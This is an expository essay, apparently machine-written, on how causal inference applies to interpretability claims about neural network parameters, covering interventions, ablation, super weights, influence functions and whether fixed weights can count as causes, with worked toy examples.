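# Causal inference and the meaning of explanations of neural network parameters

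## Parameters, interventions and causal models

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often attribute particular behaviours to particular parameters. For example, they write that some weights store a fact, or that a group of weights implements a rule. Causal inference is the study of what causal statements mean and what evidence can support them. Researchers can use its concepts of variables, manipulations and effects to ask what a causal statement about a parameter must specify to be true or false.

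In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in an early layer of Llama-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters, leaving the others unchanged. Average accuracy over seven benchmark tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights instead lowered accuracy only to 69.22%. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion on other models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Apple's summary for general readers, *The Super Weight*, states the conclusion in causal terms, saying that such weights "play a critical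 role in determining which semantically meaningful tokens are output", where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces.

The measurements are solid enough, but the claim that "that weight is responsible for the model's ability to write" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model fails when this weight is set to zero and everything else stays the same, which is what Yu and colleagues observed. It could also mean that the ability somehow resides in the weight, which the experiment does not support, just as a radio going silent without its fuse does not show that the fuse makes the music. "Ability" is vague as well. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, another language model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. How much those two weights matter to "performance" depends on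 which of these measurements is meant.

### Parameters and activations

A neural network can be written as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the parameters together. The parameters include weights, which multiply values passing through the network, and biases, which the network adds to those values. The semicolon separates x, which changes from one run to the next, from θ, which stays the same.

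In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the input as a⁽⁰⁾. Each layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ from a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ using a function that depends on the parameters θ, and the last of these values is the output. An activation is a value that the network computes from a particular input before the output.

An activation can have the same value on every run without being a parameter. The weight that Yu and colleagues zeroed normally helps to produce a very large activation, which they call the super activation. Its size and position are the same for every prompt, but it is still an activation, because the network computes it anew on every run and a researcher can overwrite it during a run without changing θ.

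### The three-path network

Language models are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have a network on which every claim is a matter of arithmetic. The three-path network has one input x, three intermediate values or "hidden units" h1, h2 and h3, and one output z:

h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x)
h3 = ReLU(x)
z = 2h1 + 3h2 − 3h3

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument when the argument is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight of 1 and then applies ReLU. The network has no biases, so θ consists of six weights: three incoming weights of 1 and the outgoing weights 2, 3 and −3.

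At x = 1, every hidden unit has the value 1, and z = 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. The contributions of h2 and h3 cancel on every input, so the network computes 2·ReLU(x). Someone who saw only its inputs and outputs would have no reason to suspect that it has three paths.

### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes, plus a rule for replacing those functions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give a standard formal version with four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩. U contains the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and P(u) is their probability distribution. V contains the endogenous variables, which are determined by the functions in F. They treat a network as such a model by taking the input as exogenous and the activations and output as endogenous.

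For the three-path network, U = {x}, V = {h1, h2, h3, z}, and F consists of the four equations above. P(u) is the frequency of each input. The model's graph has an arrow from x to each hidden unit and from each hidden unit to z.

The weights are not in this list of variables because they are part of the functions. The number 2, for example, is part of the rule that computes z from h1, h2 and h3. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, define a causal mechanism as a function that transforms some variables of a model into others. In that sense, the weights help determine the network's mechanisms. Whether a weight can also be a variable is a separate question, although Joshi and colleagues include parameters among the things one can intervene on.

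An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the function that computes it, and leaves the other functions as they were. The notation do(h1 = 0) means: delete the equation h1 = ReLU(x) and write h1 = 0 in its place. With x = 1, the equations for h2 and h3 still give 1, and the equation for z now gives

z = 2·0 + 3·1 − 3·1 = 0.

The intervention lowers the output from 2 to 0. Feeding the network x = 0 would also make h1 zero, but it would make h2 and h3 zero too. The do-operation cuts only the arrow from x to h1, so it puts the network into a state that no input produces, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.

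A model of this kind describes the network's own computation. McGrath and colleagues do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data, so the model is not evidence about whether a network that writes about smoking and cancer is right about the causes of cancer. The four equations also do not explain why training produced an outgoing weight of 2. Explaining that would require a different causal model, with the training data and the training procedure among its variables.

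### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do-notation, sorts causal questions into three kinds, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls them *seeing*, *doing* and *imagining* for short and gives the formula for each. In the three-path network, all three kinds of question can be about the same event, h2 being 0. Suppose the inputs −1, 1 and 2 each occur a third of the time.

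- Association, P(z | h2 = 0): on the runs where h2 happens to be 0, z is 0 as well, because only the input −1 leads to such a run and it makes every hidden unit zero.
- Intervention, P(z | do(h2 = 0)): if a researcher forces h2 to 0 on every run, z comes out as 0, −1 or −2, according to whether x is −1, 1 or 2.
- Counterfactual, P(z with h2 = 0 | z was in fact 2): the run that ended in z = 2 must have had x = 1, and had h2 been 0 on that run, z would have been −1.

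Evidence for one kind of answer does not automatically support another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, then refusal is decodable there, but changing those activations might not affect refusal, since an earlier layer could influence both. If a researcher changes them and refusals become more frequent, that establishes an effect under the conditions tested. Asking what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires holding everything else about that run fixed.

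In a pilot study, the same researchers compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports, and they call these cases potential gaps. The comparison depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a rung of the causal ladder, but some writers may use such verbs out of habit, without intending so strong a claim.

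Questions on different rungs can also have the same answer. Seeing x = 2, setting x to 2, and asking what would have happened on some other run had x been 2 all give z = 4, because nothing inside the model causes x. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) reports a general result of this kind for language models, that the distributions on all three rungs take the same form when one conditions only on the input. According to the paper, the interpretations still differ, since an observation concerns what happened and a counterfactual concerns what might have happened. The answers also differ for questions about h2, as shown above.

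### Ablation and activation patching

Interpretability researchers often use two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. Ablation sets part of the network to zero or another reference value to see what changes. Activation patching runs the network on one input, replaces an activation with its value from another input, and records the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call this an interchange intervention in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

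The two overlap because an ablation can use a value from another input as its reference value. McGrath and colleagues ablate this way, using activations from 15 other prompts as replacements. They found that the effects of single replacements varied considerably, so a reliable estimate required averaging over many.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, measure the result as the output on a normal run minus the output after the intervention. They mention three common sources for the replacement value: zero, the mean over many inputs, and another input. On the three-path network at x = 1, where z is normally 2, the choice decides the outcome:

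| Replacement for h1 | New h1 | New z | Normal z minus new z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean over the inputs −1, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value from the input x = 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Each of these numbers is the exact effect of a different replacement, so "the effect of h1" could refer to any of them unless the replacement is specified.

Researchers ablate parameters as well as activations. Changing the outgoing weight of h1 from 2 to 0 changes the function for z to 3h2 − 3h3, and at x = 1 the output is again 0, but here h1 keeps its value of 1. The experiment on Llama-7B also ablated a weight in this way. The hidden unit in front of the weight still computed its value, and the network multiplied that value by zero.

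### What full access leaves open

Much of the difficulty of causal inference in other fields comes from what researchers cannot observe or do. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, and many relevant facts about the patient are unobserved. A researcher who has a neural network's parameters can read every activation, set any of them to any value, and run the same input again with a single change. (If a language model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to fix the random numbers.) Geiger and colleagues therefore describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual problems of unobserved causes do not arise. Saphra and Wiegreffe contrast networks with the human brain, where such experiments are not possible.

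The causal graph is also available from the start. Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph, the full record of which values feed into which, as a complete causal graph from input to output. But a graph with millions of nodes explains very little to a person, so researchers use larger units as the variables. A unit might be one neuron, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations. Even if researchers consider only groups of neurons, n neurons allow 2ⁿ groups. Geiger and colleagues regard the real challenge as finding a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to such units, a relation called causal abstraction.

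The super weight shows how much the choice of where to intervene matters. Yu and colleagues locate it in Llama-2-7B, on the connection from hidden unit 7890 in layer 1 to one channel of that layer's output. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a "super neuron" in layer 1, also numbered 7890. One can thus attribute the effect to the weight, the neuron before it or the activation after it, and each attribution implies a different intervention.

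A further experiment on Llama-7B shows that these descriptions are not interchangeable. Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, then manually restored the super activation at the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss caused by the deletion. If the weight mattered only through that one activation, accuracy should have recovered fully. The weight also acts on the same channel at every other position in the text, which may account for part of the remaining loss. Deleting the weight shrinks the activation by 75%, so the weight is not the activation's only source.

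The choice of intervention matters as much as the choice of variable. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, and found that some amplification made the models very slightly more accurate. The trained value of such a weight is therefore vital to the model when compared with zero, but a little worse than a somewhat larger value.

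## Three causal questions one can ask about a weight

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which cancer patients will develop a blood clot, and the model multiplies one blood measurement by a weight of 0.8. Someone who asks for the causal meaning of that 0.8 may want to know whether the measured substance causes clots, what in training made the weight 0.8 rather than 0.3, or how the weight affects the prediction when the model runs. The first question is about the patients, the second about the training process, and the third about the trained model, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another.

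### Whether the weight measures a cause in the world

A small example shows how far apart the answers can be. Let Z and e be independent random quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let them determine two others:

X = Z + e
Y = 2Z

Z causes both X and Y, so statisticians call it a confounder. X has no effect on Y. A researcher who has records of X and Y, but not of Z, fits a linear predictor Ŷ = wX by minimising the average squared error. The best slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 2, because X and Y share only Z, and Y contains it twice. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, so w = 1. The predictor is somewhat useful, since Y has variance 4 and the error, Y − X = Z − e, has variance 2.

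If we intervene to raise X by 1, the prediction rises by exactly 1, but Y in the world doesn't change because it is still 2Z. The number 1 is therefore the correct causal effect of X on the prediction, but not on Y.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recall a medical case with the same structure. An algorithm trained to predict deaths from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because hospital policy was to admit asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, where they got better treatment. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide who could safely stay at home would have put asthmatics in danger.

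They also separate several meanings of an input's "importance", including how much the model's output changes when the input changes, how much the input adds to predictive accuracy, and how much the real outcome would change if somebody intervened on the input. In the example above, X has an effect of 1 on the output and halves the variance of the error, but its effect on Y is 0.

### Assumptions that would license a causal reading

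If the researcher also records Z and fits a predictor with both inputs, the slope for X becomes 0 and the slope for Z becomes 2. The slope for X now equals the effect of X on Y. Adding Z works because it is the only common cause of X and Y.

The general condition is Pearl's back-door criterion. A back-door path is any route between X and Y in the causal graph, whichever way its arrows point, that begins with an arrow into X; here it is X ← Z → Y. To estimate the effect of X on Y, one needs a set of other variables that blocks every such path and contains nothing that X itself affects. Given such a set, one takes the expected value of Y at X = x for each value of those variables, and averages over how often those values occur:

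E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_Z[ E[Y | X = x, Z] ]

In the example, the inner expectation is 2Z for every x, so the average is 0 for every x and the estimated effect is correctly 0. Adjusting for more variables does not always help. If two variables both affect a third, holding the third fixed can create a non-causal association between them.

The same formula defines the partial dependence plot, a common chart of how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies and the others keep their values from the data. Zhao and Hastie noticed this and concluded that such a plot shows an effect in the world if the model is close to the real relationship and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. The criterion fails if an unmeasured confounder leaves a path open, and one cannot tell from the model's accuracy whether such a confounder exists.

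Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, prices tend to rise with distance from the employment centres, but the adjusted curves fall, which suggests that people pay more to live close to work. For air pollution, the curves were nearly flat up to a fairly high pollution level and then dropped. To interpret that drop as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution causes none of the other recorded variables and that those variables block every back-door path. They describe these assumptions as their own subjective judgment and leave open whether the drop is causal.

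One can also read the same curve as a claim about the model alone. According to *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023), a partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect on the model's output, meaning the effect of changing one input while the other inputs keep their original values. An analyst can compute that effect by running the model, even if the data contain hidden confounders.

Even when one coefficient has a sound causal reading, its neighbours may not. Change the example so that X does affect Y:

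X = Z + e
Y = 2Z + X

A regression on both inputs gives 1 for X and 2 for Z. The 1 is the effect of X, but the 2 is only the part of Z's effect that does not pass through X. Raising Z by 1 also raises X by 1, so Y rises by 3 in total. Epidemiologists call treating both coefficients as total effects the Table 2 fallacy, a name taken from *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013), which warned against reporting the coefficients of confounders in the same table as the effect under study. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the problem to one model applying the same set of adjustments to all its variables, when different variables need different sets.

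This mistake is easy to make with predictive models because their builders choose inputs for accuracy. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients. Its builders cut twenty candidate inputs down to two, the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun, so it is a good predictor of clots but a poor target for preventing them. Estimating the effect of chemotherapy on the risk of clots would require a different model. Based on the paper's causal diagram, that model would include age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, but leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy affects the risk partly through platelets.

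A weight inside a neural network is even harder to read as a claim about the world, since it usually multiplies an activation that doesn't correspond to any recorded variable. Even the inputs can be hard to interpret. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) object in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that causal explanations of image models tend to be about pixels rather than interpretable features.

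Some researchers use weights as evidence about the world, but they build networks for that purpose. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes a method that trains small networks to predict each variable from all the others, then multiplies the weights along every path from an input to an output. If every product is zero, the method draws no arrow between the two variables. It always returns a complete causal diagram, but with no guarantee that any of the arrows is right. Another method, which compares networks built on rival diagrams, found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and drew it backwards in 35. Buijsman thinks diagrams extracted from predictive models can be a starting point for causal explanations, but that accurate prediction does not make them correct.

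### What in training gave the weight its value

The usual precise version of this question is counterfactual: would the weight have been different if this example had been left out of the training data? On a small enough dataset, one can check directly. Suppose the predictor Ŷ = wX learns from three (x, y) examples: (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 2). All three could have come from the first pair of equations above. The least-squares weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 6/6 = 1. Without (1, 2), it is 4/5 = 0.8.

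Retraining once for every example is out of the question for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model instead. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the standard formula for the parameters without example k:

θ₋ₖ ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*)

Here θ* denotes the trained parameters and N the number of examples. The gradient ∇ℓₖ gives the direction in which the loss on example k rises fastest, and removing that example lets the parameters drift in that direction. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move. Dividing by H makes the estimated change smaller in directions where the data constrain the parameters tightly.

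With a loss of ½(wx − y)² per example, H is the average of x², which is 2. For the example (1, 2), the gradient at w = 1 is (1 − 2)·1 = −1, so the estimate is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| Example left out | Gradient at w = 1 | Estimated w | Exact w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.167 | 1.2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the estimated change in w is slightly too small (0.167 instead of 0.2) because the formula still counts the missing example when it computes H. The last row shows a limit of the counterfactual itself. Leaving out (2, 2) alone does not change the weight, but it does change the effect of removing (1, 2), which lowers the weight to 0.8 when (2, 2) is present and to 0 when it is absent.

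The derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that large networks violate both assumptions because H may have no inverse, in which case no unique answer exists, and because developers usually stop training before the parameters settle. Bae and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Two of these parts, the straight-line approximation and the approximate handling of H⁻¹, are errors in the ordinary sense. In most of the networks, they were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

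The larger parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining arise because the two methods answer different questions. Influence functions describe what happens when training continues from the finished network, while retraining starts again from random weights. In practice the estimates also include a term that keeps the parameters near their present values. And if the original training stopped early, retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer their own question, which is roughly how the network would change if it dropped one example while keeping its other predictions much as they are. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that one should specify the target before judging the approximation. It also notes that the target is more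 complicated when a system's behaviour affects the data it receives later, because leaving out one event then changes the later data too.

### Retraining with another random seed

Training normally begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. This matters for claims about one weight, as we can see in a slightly larger predictor with two hidden units, h1 = x and h2 = x, and output a·h1 + b·h2. Its slope is a + b. Gradient descent trains it on the same three examples by moving the weights step by step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Each step changes a and b by the same amount, because they multiply the same value.

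If both weights start at 0, they end at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If they start at a = 1 and b = 0, the slope is already right, so they don't change. Without the example (1, 2), training from the first starting point gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.4, and training from the second gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.1. Removing the example therefore lowers a by 0.1 in both cases. But someone who trained once with the example from the first starting point, and once without it from the second, would see a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. They might conclude that removing the example raises a by 0.4, which has the wrong sign and is four times the true size.

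In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose treating each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. Different measures of this difference can rank examples differently. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one example shifted the average output the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the outputs vary far more from run to run.

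Earlier researchers had found that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining badly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained networks so little that detecting the change takes many retrained networks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of tracing an example's effect through a long training run, even if the loss has many low points. On a dataset about concrete strength, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. But their networks were small, and a more demanding test is whether the method finds the right examples in a language model's training data.

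Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained counterparts on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with some property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the model trained on the full text handled the construction correctly, they took the removed sentences to be responsible and checked whether influence functions ranked them highly. The removal often had a clear effect. For example, words such as "anymore" normally need a negation. When choosing between a correct and an incorrect sentence of this kind, the largest model trained on the full text was right 86% of the time and its counterpart 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

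On average, the influence scores favoured the removed sentences, but the results for individual queries were much more uneven. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share that contained the right construction was 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", about 51% for the "anymore" type and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which a standard keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the other sentences ranked highly by influence were still loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a query about "the boy hurt himself".

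Facts were harder. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences that mention both of the things the fact relates, and many that mention only one. On Wikipedia, the full model had correctly answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supports well, and the filtered model got 261 of these wrong. It also got some right that the full model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. For those 261 facts, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things. With one method, 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. This is partly expected, since such sentences are far more common and may help the model guess. Each comparison also used a single seed, a serious limitation given what Mlodozeniec and colleagues found.

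All of these tests concern a model's outputs or its loss. None shows that a particular example gave a particular weight its value. That is harder to establish because, as the two-unit predictor illustrates, the same data can produce different individual weights but the same predictions.

### Whether the training recipe is the better explanation

If single examples explain so little, the explanation may lie in the training procedure as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue roughly this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect all of them, nobody can say how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog.

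Lillicrap and Kording argue from the premise that people meaningfully understand only what they can describe compactly. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but no one has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that recognises objects has to contain many unrelated facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children often hold them. These facts reflect a complicated world, so no short description of the trained network could do what the network does. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule do have short descriptions. They are also more useful to anyone who wants to build or alter such systems, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn.

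The same recipe can produce networks that compute differently, as the two-unit predictor shows. Both starting points lead to a slope of 1 and identical predictions, but setting b to zero halves the prediction in one network and leaves it unchanged in the other. Because the recipe and the data are the same for both networks, a researcher cannot use them to determine which one they have. Adding the seed to the recipe would determine every weight, but the researcher would still have to run the training and examine the result to learn what b does.

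A network can also change in kind during a single training run. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network appears for a long time to only memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to do well on new ones. The architecture, objective and learning rule stay the same throughout. This supports the reply only indirectly, because it compares two stages of one network rather than two finished networks.

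Lillicrap and Kording could accept all of this. They claim that there may be no compact account of a whole trained network, though they allow that someone may eventually find one. This is compatible with a short, true statement about what one weight does on one kind of input. Their argument gives reason to doubt that such statements would combine into a description of the network that a person could understand.

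### What the weight was selected for and what it now does

The word "function" can hide the difference between a question about training and a question about the finished network. Someone who says that the heart's function is to pump blood may mean that hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is a claim about past selection. Or they may mean that pumping is how the heart now helps keep the body alive. This is a claim about its present causal role, and it would be true even of a heart that formed by accident yesterday.

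A weight can matter to a network's present output even though training never changed it, and a weight that training set for a reason can have no present effect. In the run that started at a = 1 and b = 0, the whole prediction passes through a, yet training never changed a, and its value is a lucky accident of the starting point. Training kept a only in the sense that it would have corrected a wrong value, and it kept b, which contributes nothing, in the same sense. Conversely, suppose that training gave h1 in the three-path network its outgoing weight of 2 because this reduced errors on positive inputs. If the network then receives only negative inputs, h1 is always 0 and the weight has no effect on the output.

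The two claims also call for different evidence. Finding out what a weight was selected for requires the history of training, or retrained networks to compare, while finding out what it now does requires the finished network and a way to change it. In the predictor Ŷ = wX, lowering w from 1 to 0 reduces the prediction from 2 to 0 when x = 2, and has no effect when x = 0. A researcher can establish this without knowing about the confounder Z, the three training examples or the seed.

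Of the three questions, this is the one interpretability researchers can answer most directly, and usually the one they have in mind when they say that a weight implements or is responsible for something. From here on, "what a parameter does" means how the trained network's activations and outputs on specified inputs would differ if that parameter had another specified value and all other parameters were unchanged.

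## Whether a fixed parameter can be a cause

Saying what a parameter does, in the sense just defined, means comparing its actual value with another one. One objection is that a trained parameter has no other value, so it cannot cause anything:

1. A cause must be something that could have been otherwise.
2. A trained network's parameters do not vary from one input to the next.
3. So parameters are not causes. They are part of the law that relates causes to effects.

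The objection is somewhat intuitive. If the three-path network receives x = 1 and then x = 2, its output rises from 2 to 4, and we naturally attribute the rise to the input because the weights stayed the same. Similarly, we say that an apple fell because its stalk broke, and we don't usually list the gravitational constant as another cause.

### Staying the same and being unable to change

The argument has a gap, because something can stay the same for a long time and still be able to change. A thermostat that nobody touches all winter still helps keep the house at 20 degrees, and the house would have been colder at a lower setting. To close the gap, the objector would have to say that a cause must actually vary among the cases under study.

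Interventionist theories of causation do not require this. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definition, on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. Nobody has to carry out the intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably independent causal process that has "no essential connection with human action".

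To apply the definition to a weight, we can write the weight as a variable. In the three-path network, let W stand for the outgoing weight of h1:

z = W·h1 + 3h2 − 3h3, with W = 2

More generally, z = F(x, W). The network computes what it did before, but deleting the weight is now the ordinary intervention do(W = 0). This intervention changes z at x = 1, so W is a direct cause of the output for that input. W is not a direct cause of the output at x = −1, because no value of W changes z there.

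It is true that parameters do not vary between inputs, so one cannot ask what z tends to be on runs where W happens to be 0, as there are no such runs. Of the three kinds of causal question on Pearl's ladder, this rules out association for a weight in a single finished network but leaves intervention and counterfactuals.

The remaining claim is that parameters belong to the law. An objector can correctly describe the network this way, since the 2 in the original equation is part of the function for z. Setting W to 0 in one model corresponds to replacing the function for z in the other, and the two models give the same outputs as each other both before and after the change. But weights, unlike constants of nature, can be changed. Training changes them, and engineers change them again when they fine-tune a model or round its weights to save memory. The part of z = F(x, W) that most resembles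 a law is F, the rules for multiplying, adding and applying ReLU.

However, the same reply would make ReLU's threshold of zero a cause of the output, since one could just as easily turn it into a variable. The interventionist criterion for being a cause is easy to meet, and meeting it does not show that a weight belongs in an explanation.

### Changing a value and changing a rule

Philosophers of causation have terms for interventions on the rules relating variables as well as on the variables' values. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention structural if it makes a variable independent of its usual causes, and parametric if it changes how the variable depends on those causes but keeps the dependence. Assigning people incomes at random would be a structural intervention on income. Giving everyone an extra $10,000 a year would be parametric, because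 income would still depend on education and family background.

In both cases, the intervention is itself a variable with two states, on and off, and one arrow into its target. For a variable X, a structural intervention replaces P(X | causes of X) with P(X | intervention on). A parametric intervention replaces it with P(X | causes of X, intervention on), so the causes stay in the formula. On this account, altering a mechanism is as much a causal intervention as altering a value.

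| Change to the three-path network | z at x = 1 | z at x = 2 | What happens to the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | The arrow from x into h1 disappears |
| Set z to 5 | 5 | 5 | All arrows into z disappear |
| Change W from 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 | All arrows remain |
| Change W from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | Only the arrow from h1 into z disappears |

Changing W to 1 is a parametric intervention on z. Deleting W is harder to classify because it removes one of z's causes and leaves the other two. Eberhardt and Scheines describe parametric and structural interventions as opposite ends of a continuum, and deletion falls somewhere between them.

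Structural and parametric interventions also differ in how many experiments they require to discover an unknown causal graph. With N variables and no hidden common causes, a researcher who can intervene on many variables at once may need log₂(N) + 1 structural experiments (four for eight variables), but only one parametric experiment. The parametric experiment has drawbacks, including the need for larger samples. Both results also assume that no causal paths cancel each other out, and the paths through h2 and h3 violate this assumption. Since a neural network's graph is already known, the definitions are more useful here than these results.

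Earlier theories of causal abstraction mostly dealt with interventions that replace a mechanism with either a constant (a hard intervention) or a new function (a soft one). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adds *interventionals*, which are rules for building a new mechanism out of the old one. Suppose X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5. The soft intervention "make Y true when X is at most 5" and the interventional "make Y the opposite of what it would have been" have the same effect the first time. Repeating the soft intervention changes nothing more, while repeating the interventional restores the original rule.

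"Set this weight to zero and keep the rest of the layer" is an interventional, since the result depends on what the rest of the layer was. Geiger and colleagues also work out when interventionals behave like hard interventions on variables. The order of two hard interventions does not matter if they target different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier if they target the same variable. A family of interventionals with this structure is equivalent to hard interventions on a new set of variables. For example, if a rule can fix any single digit of a number, one can treat each digit as a variable.

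Setting weights to chosen values passes this test. The order in which one sets W and another weight doesn't matter, and setting W to 0 and then to 5 leaves it at 5. This is a formal justification for writing weights as variables. Halving a weight fails the test because halving it twice leaves a quarter of the original value.

### Deleting a weight by changing activations

Every deletion of a weight is equivalent to a change in activations. This is a reason to doubt that activations alone are the real causes, even though they differ from run to run and the weights do not.

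Let a layer multiply its vector of incoming activations a by a weight matrix M. One part of M may be a rank-one piece UVᵀ, the matrix that we get by multiplying each entry of a vector U by each entry of a vector V. Deleting that piece gives

(M − UVᵀ)a = Ma − U(V·a)

Here V·a is a single number, the sum of the products of matching entries in V and a. By the equation, deleting the piece has the same effect as leaving the weights alone and subtracting U(V·a) from the layer's output on every input. Because a depends on the input, so does the amount to subtract.

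For example, let M have rows (3, 1) and (2, 2), and let U = (1, 2) and V = (1, −1). The piece UVᵀ then has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2).

| Activations a | V·a | Original output Ma | Amount subtracted | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (10, 8) | (2, 4) | (8, 4) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 4) |

The same deletion leaves one output unchanged, lowers another and raises the last. A researcher who tested only a = (3, 1) would see the output fall by (2, 4), but lowering two biases by those amounts would have the same effect. The researcher would need to test several inputs to distinguish the deletion from the bias change.

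A single weight is a rank-one piece whose factors U and V each have one non-zero entry. In Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues found the super weight at row 3968, column 7003 of a matrix in layer 2. For each token, zeroing it subtracts its value times activation 7003 from output channel 3968.

So if we can legitimately say that changing activations in this way causes the model to fail, we can say the same of deleting the weight. However, not every activation change has an equivalent weight edit. For instance, patching in an activation from another prompt may not match any single weight edit that could be applied to all inputs.

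### Dividing the credit between weight and input

If both the weight and the input are causes, one way to measure how much each contributed is to set it to 0 and see how much the output changes. Suppose a unit computes z = W·h with W = 2 and h = 3, so z = 6. Setting either W or h to 0 removes all of the 6, so by this measure each factor is responsible for 100% of the output.

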